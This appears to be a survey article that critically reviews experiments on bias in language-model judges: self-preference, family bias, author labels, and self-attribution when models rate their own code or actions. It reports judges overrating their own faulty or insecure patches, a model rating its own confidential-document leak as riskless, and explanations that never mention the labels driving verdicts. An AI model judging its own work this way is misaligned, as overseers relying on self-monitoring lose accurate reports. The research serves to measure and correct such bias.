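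The difference could still have causes other than recognition. A judge that solves the question again might favour its own mistake because it reaches the same wrong answer, while the substitute gives a different one. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent but less precise results. A strong model's mistakes might also be more convincing than a weaker model's, but restricting the substitutes to models of similar overall accuracy didn't change the conclusion. Neither check rules out familiarity, because the wording of the judge's own answer may still be more predictable to it.

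The results for news summaries are harder to interpret. On these datasets, where Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to recognition, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' summaries to their own even when the others were labeled inferior. GPT-4 voted for the inferior summaries 70% of the time, but the gold labels came from GPT-5.2, and GPT-4 may have applied different standards. The labels are too uncertain for this result to show that GPT-4 undervalues its own summaries.

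Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has produced conflicting results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning greatly reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Under the new baseline, the effect was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Reasoning may prevent some wrong votes by helping the judge solve the problem, without removing its preference for its own answer on problems it still gets wrong.

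### Are more capable judges fairer?

Comparing answers of equal quality might avoid the need to decide which one is right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 general tasks. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers.

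Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, giving it a bias score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. The quality of a model's answers had no clear linear relationship with its bias.

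The study checks the judges' competence only roughly. Each model judged 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, and had to choose correctly in 80% of them. Thirteen models passed. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured the others by more than that, and three were close to neutral. Passing shows that a model can recognise a clearly better answer, but not that it could assess the questions used to measure its bias. The check may also have failed some capable models. Kimi-K2-Thinking chose correctly only 51% of the time, which is surprisingly low and may be because it had trouble answering with a single letter, as the test required.

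An item-by-item check matters less when two answers really are equal, because neither is the right choice. But the scores may not be precise enough to identify such pairs. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point gap permitted between "equal" answers. With scores this noisy, a model that usually writes better answers will tend to have slightly better ones even in the "equal" pairs, and may choose its own for that reason.

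The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer serving once as the target. If a judge picks the same winner in both orders in 80% of those pairs, the baseline is 40%, whatever style the judge prefers. The baseline therefore adjusts only for how consistently the judge chooses. If LongCat-Flash-Chat wrote in a style that every judge liked more than the two scoring models did, it would appear to favour itself. Checking whether other judges choose its answers equally often would help to show whether this is happening.

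These studies give no good reason to expect a larger judge to be less biased. The sharp fall in DBG scores with size seems to come largely from small judges guessing, and once Roytburg and colleagues remove that effect, the Qwen2.5 results on MMLU show bias rising with size. Larger models are still more accurate judges overall because they get fewer questions wrong.

### Favouring relatives

A judge may also favour models related to it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate this family bias from self-preference by fitting an equation to the judges' scores. Leaving out the terms common to all judges, it is

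$$s = b_j + k_j h + g_j\,[\text{own answer}] + f\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \varepsilon$$

As before, $b_j$ is the judge's severity or leniency. The new terms are $h$, the average human score for the answer, and $k_j$, which measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. A bracket equals 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise, so $g_j$ measures self-preference and $f$ measures a preference for other models in the same family. In the paper's illustration, $k_j$ is 0.8, $g_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are left out. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other answer 0.40.

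Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged one another's answers, while three trained annotators rated every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave higher scores to other models in their families.

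However, the human ratings may not have accounted for all the differences in quality. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but most answers scored so highly that agreement was easy. Their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the ratings missed part of a real advantage in quality, the equation would count that part as self-preference or family bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, so this could have inflated the estimates of their self-preference in particular.

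Models can also be related through their training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a judge's bias towards models trained on text generated by the judge or a model related to it preference leakage. A developer who uses one model both to write training examples and to grade the result may therefore find an improvement that would not appear with an unrelated judge. The same problem can affect the gold verdicts. Two studies, one by Chen, Wang and colleagues and the other by Yang and colleagues, tried to choose gold judges unrelated to the models being tested, but both used a Google Gemini model as a gold judge while testing Google's Gemma models.

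Developers also train models to have a particular character, which could lead a judge to favour authors with similar dispositions. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but mostly by the same amount whoever wrote the story, and judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own model family.

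## Naming the author of the answer

Most of the self-preference experiments left the author's name out of the prompt, but in ordinary use the prompt often includes one. For example, a code change may have a "submitted by" line, or a user may mention which model wrote a piece of work when asking another model to check it. These statements are author labels, and they can be true or false. The fixed-output test applies directly because an experimenter can change the label and keep the text the same.

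False labels let researchers separate the effect of an answer's text from the effect of the name attached to it. If a judge sees its own answer under its own name and another model's answer under that model's name, a higher score for its own answer could come from either the text or the name. Showing each answer under both names gives four combinations, which are enough to estimate both effects.

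### Crossing the label with the true author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this design with ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To remove differences in writing style, they had the models judge lists of ready-made sentences instead of prose. The sentences came from a pool of 200, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 it thought most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all the lists from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

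Chae and colleagues used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", without naming any model, because names had affected scores in an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues. In that experiment, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, but both judges may only have been responding to the reputation of the names.

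For each judge, the researchers chose 40 pairs of lists that the judge had scored almost equally when it saw no label. One list in each pair was by the judge and the other was by another model. The judge then scored each list under both labels. The averages were as follows.

| True author | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

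Chae and colleagues analysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of interest while allowing each judge and each list its own general level:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_A A + \beta_{LA} L A + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{list}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is 1 under the "own" label and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is 1 if the judge really made the list and 0 otherwise. The term $u$ accounts for a judge's severity and $v$ for a list's quality. From the table, the label effect $\beta_L$ is 4.91 − 4.48, or 0.43 points. The effect of the true author, $\beta_A$, is 4.50 − 4.48, or 0.02. The interaction $\beta_{LA}$, which measures whether the label matters more for the judge's own lists, is −0.01. Only the label effect is statistically significant.

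The near-zero effect of the true author is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers matched the lists using the judge's own unlabelled scores. If a judge had overrated its own lists in that round, they would have been matched with better lists by other models, and $\beta_A$ would still have come out near zero. The unlabelled scores are more informative. Seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher averages, but the one with the largest gap, Kimi K2.6, also received some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for severity and quality and dropping two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two neighbouring scores. Self-preference still varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in an analysis of all ten, so some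 judges probably favour their own lists and others do the reverse.

The label effect was much more uniform. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under "another model's", with gaps from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the unlabelled ones to see which label was responsible. Six judges both raised scores for "own" lists and lowered them for "another model's". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. These directions are less certain than the gap between the labels, because only the labelled prompts opened with wording about where the list came from. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which could be a reaction to the added wording. A placebo label, which adds words without useful information about the author, would have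 helped show whether it was.

The effect also appeared in a smaller test on research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### Ratings and corrections

A label naming an answer's author could change a judge's score without changing any decision that depends on the judge. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested for effects on both scores and decisions. They showed each model a proposed answer attributed to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody, and asked for either a reliability rating or the model's own final answer. The final answer shows whether the model corrects a mistake in the proposed one.

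Across 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a 7-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another assistant. That is about a quarter of the effect in the story experiment, which also used a 7-point scale. Compared with no attribution, the "own" label raised the score by about 0.06 points and the "other" label lowered it by about 0.05, though the second figure is compatible with no effect.

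The labels made no difference to correction. In the matched comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. A test that every version passes can't reveal a difference, so Satla and Nagaraj's 60 harder reasoning questions, taken from a public benchmark, are more useful. On these questions, the share of wrong answers that the original group of 18 versions corrected differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two labels (95% interval −1.3 to 1.5). Two further groups also showed no clear difference.

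The 18 versions corrected slightly fewer mistakes when the prompt named an author than when the answer was unattributed, by 1.4 points for "own" and 1.7 for "other". The later groups didn't clearly show the same drop. A weakness of the main rating comparison is that the analysis excluded about a third of the replies in that dataset because they failed the rules for a usable response.

The reason the two studies found effects of such different sizes isn't settled. One possibility is that a judge can check the answer to a reasoning question, while nobody can prove that one list of story elements is better than another. Satla and Nagaraj suggest that strong evidence about the answer may override the label, and propose testing this with questions of graded difficulty. The studies also used different models and worded the labels differently. Even a shift of 0.1 points could matter where the judge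 ranks close answers or applies a pass mark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a self-preference evaluation, which checks whether a model rates a transcript more favourably when the prompt says that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the card, the bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Because the label names Claude, a higher rating could reflect a model's preference for its own work, Claude's reputation, or both. Giving the same labelled transcripts to other companies' models would help to separate the two effects.

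### Human, machine and national labels

A label can also identify the author as a person or a machine. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the structure of health care. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statement either had no named author or was attributed to a person, a person from one of three countries, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

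The models' agreement with a statement depended little on whether it was attributed to a person or a language model. Compared with no label, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points for three of the models and raised it by 0.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Attributing it to "a person" moved the ratings in the same direction, so part of each change came from adding a label of any kind. Three of the four models also agreed less with a statement when told they had written it, whereas most judges in the story experiment did the opposite.

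The author's stated nationality mattered far more. When the author was given as "a person from China", DeepSeek's model agreed 6.2 points less on average than with no label, and 24.4 points less on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation cited a conflict with the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA".

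Germani and Spitale think the models were assessing whether the opinion fitted the stated author's country. If so, the label changed the question the model was answering. They measured agreement with an opinion rather than how well it was argued, which makes this change easier. The national effects therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates of how naming a country would affect scores for code or mathematics.

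In academic peer review, the usual worry is that authors' prestige sways reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper appeared in three versions, with its authors hidden, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from invented small institutions. In that order, Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The affiliations didn't significantly affect how many deliberately inserted errors the models found either.

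This is weaker evidence of fairness than it first appears. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, but the models' text-only averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. If a reviewer gives nearly every paper a 7, its scores can't reveal much preference for famous universities. The models also missed 88% of the inserted errors under the ordinary prompt. Alharbi's result is a good reason not to assume that every label has an effect, but it can't show that a reviewer better at telling good papers from bad would ignore prestige.

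### Model names in code review

A code-review experiment from September 2026 used real model names and included the placebo labels that the story experiment lacked. The experimenter had a model write short Python functions, each in a working version and a version with one inserted bug, and ran tests to confirm that only the working version passed. Three open-weight reviewers, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, then chose whether to merge the code or test it first. According to the prompt, a test would take three minutes and merging a bug would waste two hours. Only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted the code changed between conditions.

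The outcome was the reviewer's probability of merging, averaged over the working and faulty versions of 63 functions. Reading this probability directly from the model avoids sampling noise. The placebos were names with no reputation, including an invented model name. The table shows how Qwen's probability of merging changed when the instructions were in English, Polish or Chinese, while the code and the line naming the author stayed the same.

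| Comparison | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless name, against no name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Other developers' models that Qwen recognised, against no name | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| "Claude Opus 4.6", against no name | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |
| American models, against Chinese models | +0.027 | −0.012 | −0.039 |

In English, Qwen became 10 points more trusting when given a recognised model name, but a meaningless name (first row) had more than three-quarters of that effect. Subtracting this placebo effect leaves 2.3 points that could reflect the models' reputations. Without the placebo, an experimenter would have attributed all 10 points to the recognised names.

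The placebo shows that the effect of having any name in the prompt depended on the language. It made Qwen more likely to merge in English and less likely in Chinese and Polish. The Claude name, however, raised the probability of merging above the placebo in all three languages, by about 11 points in English and Chinese and 5 in Polish. The apparent preference for American models did reverse between languages, and an experiment in English alone would have made it easy to report that preference as a fact about Qwen.

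These effects are large compared with the reviewer's ability to find bugs. With English instructions and no author named, Qwen's probability of merging was 0.16 for working code and 0.09 for faulty code. Adding "Claude Opus 4.6" raised the average probability by 0.19, more than the 0.07 difference between working and faulty code.

The other reviewers reacted differently. Any name made gpt-oss-120b more cautious. It penalised the label "an external assistant" most, by 0.20, though that label names no model. It was most lenient towards the names of models from OpenAI, its own developer, and Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. In English, Qwen ranked models from its own developer, Alibaba, last. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable when recalculated on half the items, but the rankings didn't agree with one another. The only correlations between reviewers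 that were distinguishable from zero were negative. No reviewer consistently favoured models from its own country or with its own kind of licence.

A reviewer that can't tell whether code works might reasonably use the author's record to decide whether a three-minute test is worthwhile. The name would then be evidence, though it would still confound any comparison of code quality based on the reviewer's decisions. But three conflicting rankings can't all reflect the same record of reliability. The training data of all three reviewers also ended too early to cover models released in 2025 or 2026, so Qwen was probably responding to the Claude brand and not to anything it knew about Opus 4.6.

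The experiment was small. It used no closed models, and the reviewers answered without a reasoning step. Such a step might have helped them find the bugs and rely less on the name. One model generated all the code. The experimenter checked ten of the 63 functions and relied on an AI agent to screen the rest. The statistical intervals account only for the choice of functions, so they don't show how the results would change with other prompts. The result most likely to carry over is that a comparison between a named author and no name includes the effect of adding a name.

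### Whether judges mention the label

If a judge's explanation showed that it chose an answer because an expert wrote it, a reader could discount the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges' explanations mention this kind of influence. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. Each text carried a label such as "written by a human author" or "generated by a large language model". The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

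GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as written by an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. For stories, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" shifted the selection rate by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The study calls these figures verdict shift rates and defines them as the share of verdicts that change, but it calculates them as the net difference between the two selection rates. Changes in opposite directions cancel, so the true share of changed verdicts could be higher. The study also ranks the labels in the order expert, human, language model and unknown, but some of the differences behind this ranking are only three to seven points, which is too small to establish an order from 100 pairs.

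Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned a label. If the label decided at least 16 of 100 verdicts, some of the explanations should have mentioned it, though not all, because most verdicts stayed the same when the labels moved.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. It kept the earlier study's labels for the text's authorship and date, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Mentions of human or machine authorship remained rare, at 2% or less for every judge. Results for the other labels varied more.

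| Judge and texts | Labels compared | Net shift towards the first label (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stories | Human, language model | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, stories | Human, language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025, in 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated, uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Written in 2025, in 1950 | 32 | 57% |
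| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black, White author | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts moved by 71 points, but the date never appeared in its explanations. The author's ethnicity appeared in nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual answers, yet its verdicts barely shifted. Searching explanations for mentions of a label would therefore miss some strong effects and flag labels with little or no net effect.

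The prompt may have discouraged disclosure. It asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, and a judge could take that as a request to describe only the response. Asking directly whether the label influenced the verdict might produce more admissions, but these results give no reason to think the answers would be accurate. Swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change is a more reliable check.

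### Hiding the name from the judge

If a judge scores outputs one at a time and doesn't need to know who wrote them, the obvious control is to delete the author label, so that neither a stated reputation nor a claim that the work is the judge's own can affect the score. Deleting the label is better than replacing it with "unknown author" or "an external assistant", because both phrases lowered verdicts in some of these experiments. If the format requires an author field, using the same neutral entry for every output prevents the field from directly favouring one system, although it may still shift all the scores relative to a pass mark.

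Deleting the line that names the author may not be enough to hide who it is. To anonymize the conference papers, Alharbi removed the author block, the acknowledgements and the reference list (people tend to cite themselves), and cropped the page headers that showed where accepted papers had appeared. A model's output can contain similar clues, such as the model's name in a comment or a signature at the end. When several agents discuss an output before the judge sees it, their comments can also reveal the name.

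The content may still identify the author. In the story experiment, a simple classifier could name the model behind a list 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, even though every model had chosen from the same sentences. But the classifier had other lists from each model to compare, which a judge with a single list in its prompt doesn't have. The judges also showed no self-preference on average when scoring unlabelled lists, which suggests that they made little use of these patterns. Ordinary prose gives a judge more to recognise, and hiding names doesn't remove a preference for familiar wording.

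Blinding the judge to the author's name withholds useful information when the author's record is relevant, as in deciding which code to test. A developer can have the judge assess the code without a name, then use the author's measured error rate, if there is one, to decide how much further checking the code needs. Even without a name, the conversation can imply who wrote the answer, as when the answer is in the judge's own earlier turn.

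## Judging from the author's place in the conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's own replies. Developers can put any text in either place, so the same draft can look like something the user pasted in or something the judge just wrote, even if nobody names an author. This implied authorship can change the judge's verdict even when the output is the same.

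### Three places for the same output

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the output stands | When the judge gives its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | In the user's message | In its first reply |
| Previous turn | In the judge's own earlier reply | In a new reply, after the user asks for a rating |
| Same turn | In the reply the judge is still writing | Later in that reply |

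Pasting a draft into a new chat creates the first arrangement, replying to a draft with "now rate that out of 10" creates the second, and asking for a piece of code and a score for it in the same prompt creates the third.

Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a judge's tendency to rate an output as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the judge produced it. An author label states authorship in words and can accompany any of the three arrangements. Self-preference between competing answers differs from self-attribution bias because the competing answers have different texts.

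The output's true origin can vary too. The judge may assess what the same model has just produced (on-policy judging) or fixed outputs from elsewhere, such as another model's code (off-policy judging). If an experimenter inserts another model's code into the judge's earlier turn, the implied authorship is false.

### How implied authorship changed the ratings

Khullar and colleagues count ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but list eleven. In the main coding task, the models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and rated the patches' correctness out of 10. The researchers chose problems that an older model had failed to solve, to get plenty of wrong patches, and used the benchmark's own tests to determine which patches were correct.

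They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{pass}} > s_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{pass}} = s_{\text{fail}})$$

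When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The share of pairs that GPT-5 ranked wrongly therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and then 11%.

General leniency can't explain this fall, because adding a point to every rating would leave the order of the patches unchanged. GPT-5's ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of passing ones. The scale's upper limit may partly explain the difference, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, the rating is less useful to a developer who relies on it to catch bad code.

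The researchers found similar shifts when judges assessed code security. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that the judge had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not all models showed it on every task.

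Author labels had much less effect. The researchers showed judges the same insecure patches in fresh conversations and either said that the judge had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A judge's average ratings under these prompts typically differed by at most half a point on the 10-point scale. This doesn't rule out the label effects that Chae and colleagues and Satla and Nagaraj found, which were of similar size or smaller.

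When Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating the security of code, the bias sometimes weakened, but not consistently. They think it may have weakened because a long stretch of new text makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

### Does it matter who really wrote the code?

Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC in judging GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were presented as Claude's own work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest on-policy, and that a developer who tests a judge only on fixed examples may overestimate how well it will check its own work.

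This comparison changes both the judge and whether the judge wrote the code. The paper's text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout, but according to the figure's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude was the outside judge. GPT-5 may be easier to sway when code is placed in its earlier turn, whoever wrote the code, so the figure can't show that GPT-5 would have done better on another model's patches. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is unaffected, because GPT-5 was the judge in both arrangements.

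The paper's model-by-model matrix is better suited to that question. Each model rates patches by every model, and each cell gives the average change in rating when a patch moves from a fresh conversation to the judge's previous turn. Call this change $\Delta_{jw}$ for judge $j$ and writer $w$, and suppose that it has three parts:

$$\Delta_{jw} = f_j + h_w + a\,[j = w]$$

Here $f_j$ is how much the arrangement sways judge $j$ in general, $h_w$ is how much writer $w$'s patches gain with any judge, and $a$ is the extra change when the judge is the writer. For GPT-5 (G) and Claude Sonnet 4 (S), the four relevant cells give

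$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\Delta_{GG} + \Delta_{SS}) - (\Delta_{GS} + \Delta_{SG})\right]$$

The other terms cancel. Across the full matrix, the biggest increases are mostly on the diagonal, where models judge their own patches. This is good evidence that true authorship matters and that GPT-5's suggestibility as a judge does not fully explain the result.

But the matrix contains average changes in rating, and a judge could rate all its own patches one point higher without becoming any worse at separating good from bad. The matrix therefore supports the claim that judges are more lenient towards their own work, but it doesn't show that the loss of AUROC depends on authorship. Calculating the AUROC for each cell would test that directly.

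The judges in the cross-model experiments may also have been told that a different model had generated the output, as the paper's appendix indicates. If so, the off-diagonal cells differ in their author label as well as their true author. Labels made little difference in fresh conversations, but they may matter more when they contradict the structure of the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to stick to their own earlier answer when they could see it. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. The models then changed their minds 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden.

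### Inserted text can have an effect too

A judge can show this bias even when it didn't produce the output. An earlier version of Khullar and colleagues' study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), included 65 high-risk situations, such as an email with a phishing link, in which the researchers supplied the risky action. Judges rated the action's risk at 82 out of 100 on average before the conversation showed them taking it, and at 61 afterward. The drop was smaller, at 15.6 points, when they were asked for the rating in the same turn as the action.

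These drops may partly reflect the questions, because the first rating concerned an action that hadn't happened yet, while the later ones concerned an action already taken. The 2026 paper also excludes cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. Such a model might well have rated the action harshly, so excluding these cases could make the average shift look more lenient.

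Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a related test in which only the speaker changed. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion of corrections lost when the mistake moves to the model's reply:

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{mistake in model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{mistake in user's message})}$$

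The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that weren't trained to reason at length. However, nobody asked these models for a verdict, and when the mistake was in its own reply, the model carried on writing. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so a direct request to check the answer might also remove much of it. Tsui attributes the effect to the speaker's role and not to authorship, since the mistakes were inserted and not written by the model. When models had made the mistakes themselves, moving the mistakes to the user's message led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

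Judges may also not accept inserted text as their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, disowned 9% to 35% of inserted text that went against its preferences, but none of the text it had written. Some models were also more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own than failed ones. A weak off-policy effect could therefore mean that the judge noticed the substitution and would have been biased by a more convincing one.

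*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers one possible reason for the difference. It measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B was about each next word as it read various texts. The model was less uncertain when reading its own writing and when the text was in its own turn of the conversation, and each factor contributed separately. Before its training as an assistant, the model showed little of either effect. So a model processes its own text differently, at least in this sense, but the experiment involved no ratings and can't show that lower uncertainty makes a judge lenient.

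### Do authors resist corrections?

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no detectable difference between models that had written a draft and models that read it fresh. Models wrote replies to prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. The researchers kept 85 drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in that same conversation, and a model from a different family made the same decision in a fresh one. The researchers repeated each decision three times.

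Authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and fresh readers rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7). This would suggest that authors are at most slightly more resistant than fresh readers, but only if the readers were no stricter in general than the authors. Authors' rejection rates were between 13.7% and 17.5% in all four families, while the readers' rates ranged from 8.8% for drafts by GPT-4o-mini to 43.6% for drafts by Llama 3.3 70B.

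Guey and Bougault rotated the models between the roles of author and fresh reader, which would help cancel differences in strictness if each model filled both roles equally often. But GPT-4o-mini wrote 34 of the drafts and Llama only 13. The researchers say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. Using the same model in both roles for each draft would have removed the difference in strictness.

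The study also differs from Khullar and colleagues' coding experiment in what it measures.

| | Khullar and colleagues, code correctness | Guey and Bougault |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Its own patch | A proposed edit to its own draft |
| Verdict | Score out of 10 | Accept or reject |
| Gold label | Software tests | A program that checks the instructions |
| Compared with | The same model in a fresh conversation | A different model in a fresh conversation |
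| Models | Ten, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Error that would reveal bias | Overrating a patch that fails | Rejecting an edit that works |

The last row matters most. The results are compatible because a model could overrate its own faulty work when it has to find the fault itself, yet accept a correction once someone proposes one. Every edit in the main experiment was good, so a model that accepted everything would have made no errors. Checking whether a reply is in capital letters is also much easier than working out whether a patch will pass its tests, so there is less room for authorship to influence the verdict.

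When authors rejected a good edit, they named a flaw in it 38 times out of 39 and said they preferred the original only once. Some objections were reasonable, such as that an edit had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, a flaw the checking program would ignore. But the reasons a judge gives may omit what influenced it, as the experiments with author labels showed.

### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

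Moving the output to a fresh conversation is an obvious remedy. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). The same model planted five errors in each output and then reviewed the outputs under four conditions. The table shows each run's F1 score, a percentage that combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found.

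| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The full conversation | 25.7 | 28.6 | Excluded |
| Repeated self-review | The full conversation and a first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| Review with the request | The original request and the output | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Cross-context review | Only the output | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that cross-context review beat all three alternatives, but Song later withdrew most of that claim. Averaged over the runs, cross-context review scored 28.6 and a single self-review 27.1, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.26). Its advantage over reviewing with the original request wasn't significant either (p = 0.057). Only its advantage over repeated self-review was significant (28.6 against 21.7, p = 0.004), and that advantage was absent in the third run.

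The comparison that held up is a poor test of implied authorship, because the repeated self-review also had the first review in its context, which could have affected the second verdict. Comparing cross-context review with a single self-review avoids this problem, but the evidence for a benefit in that comparison is weak.

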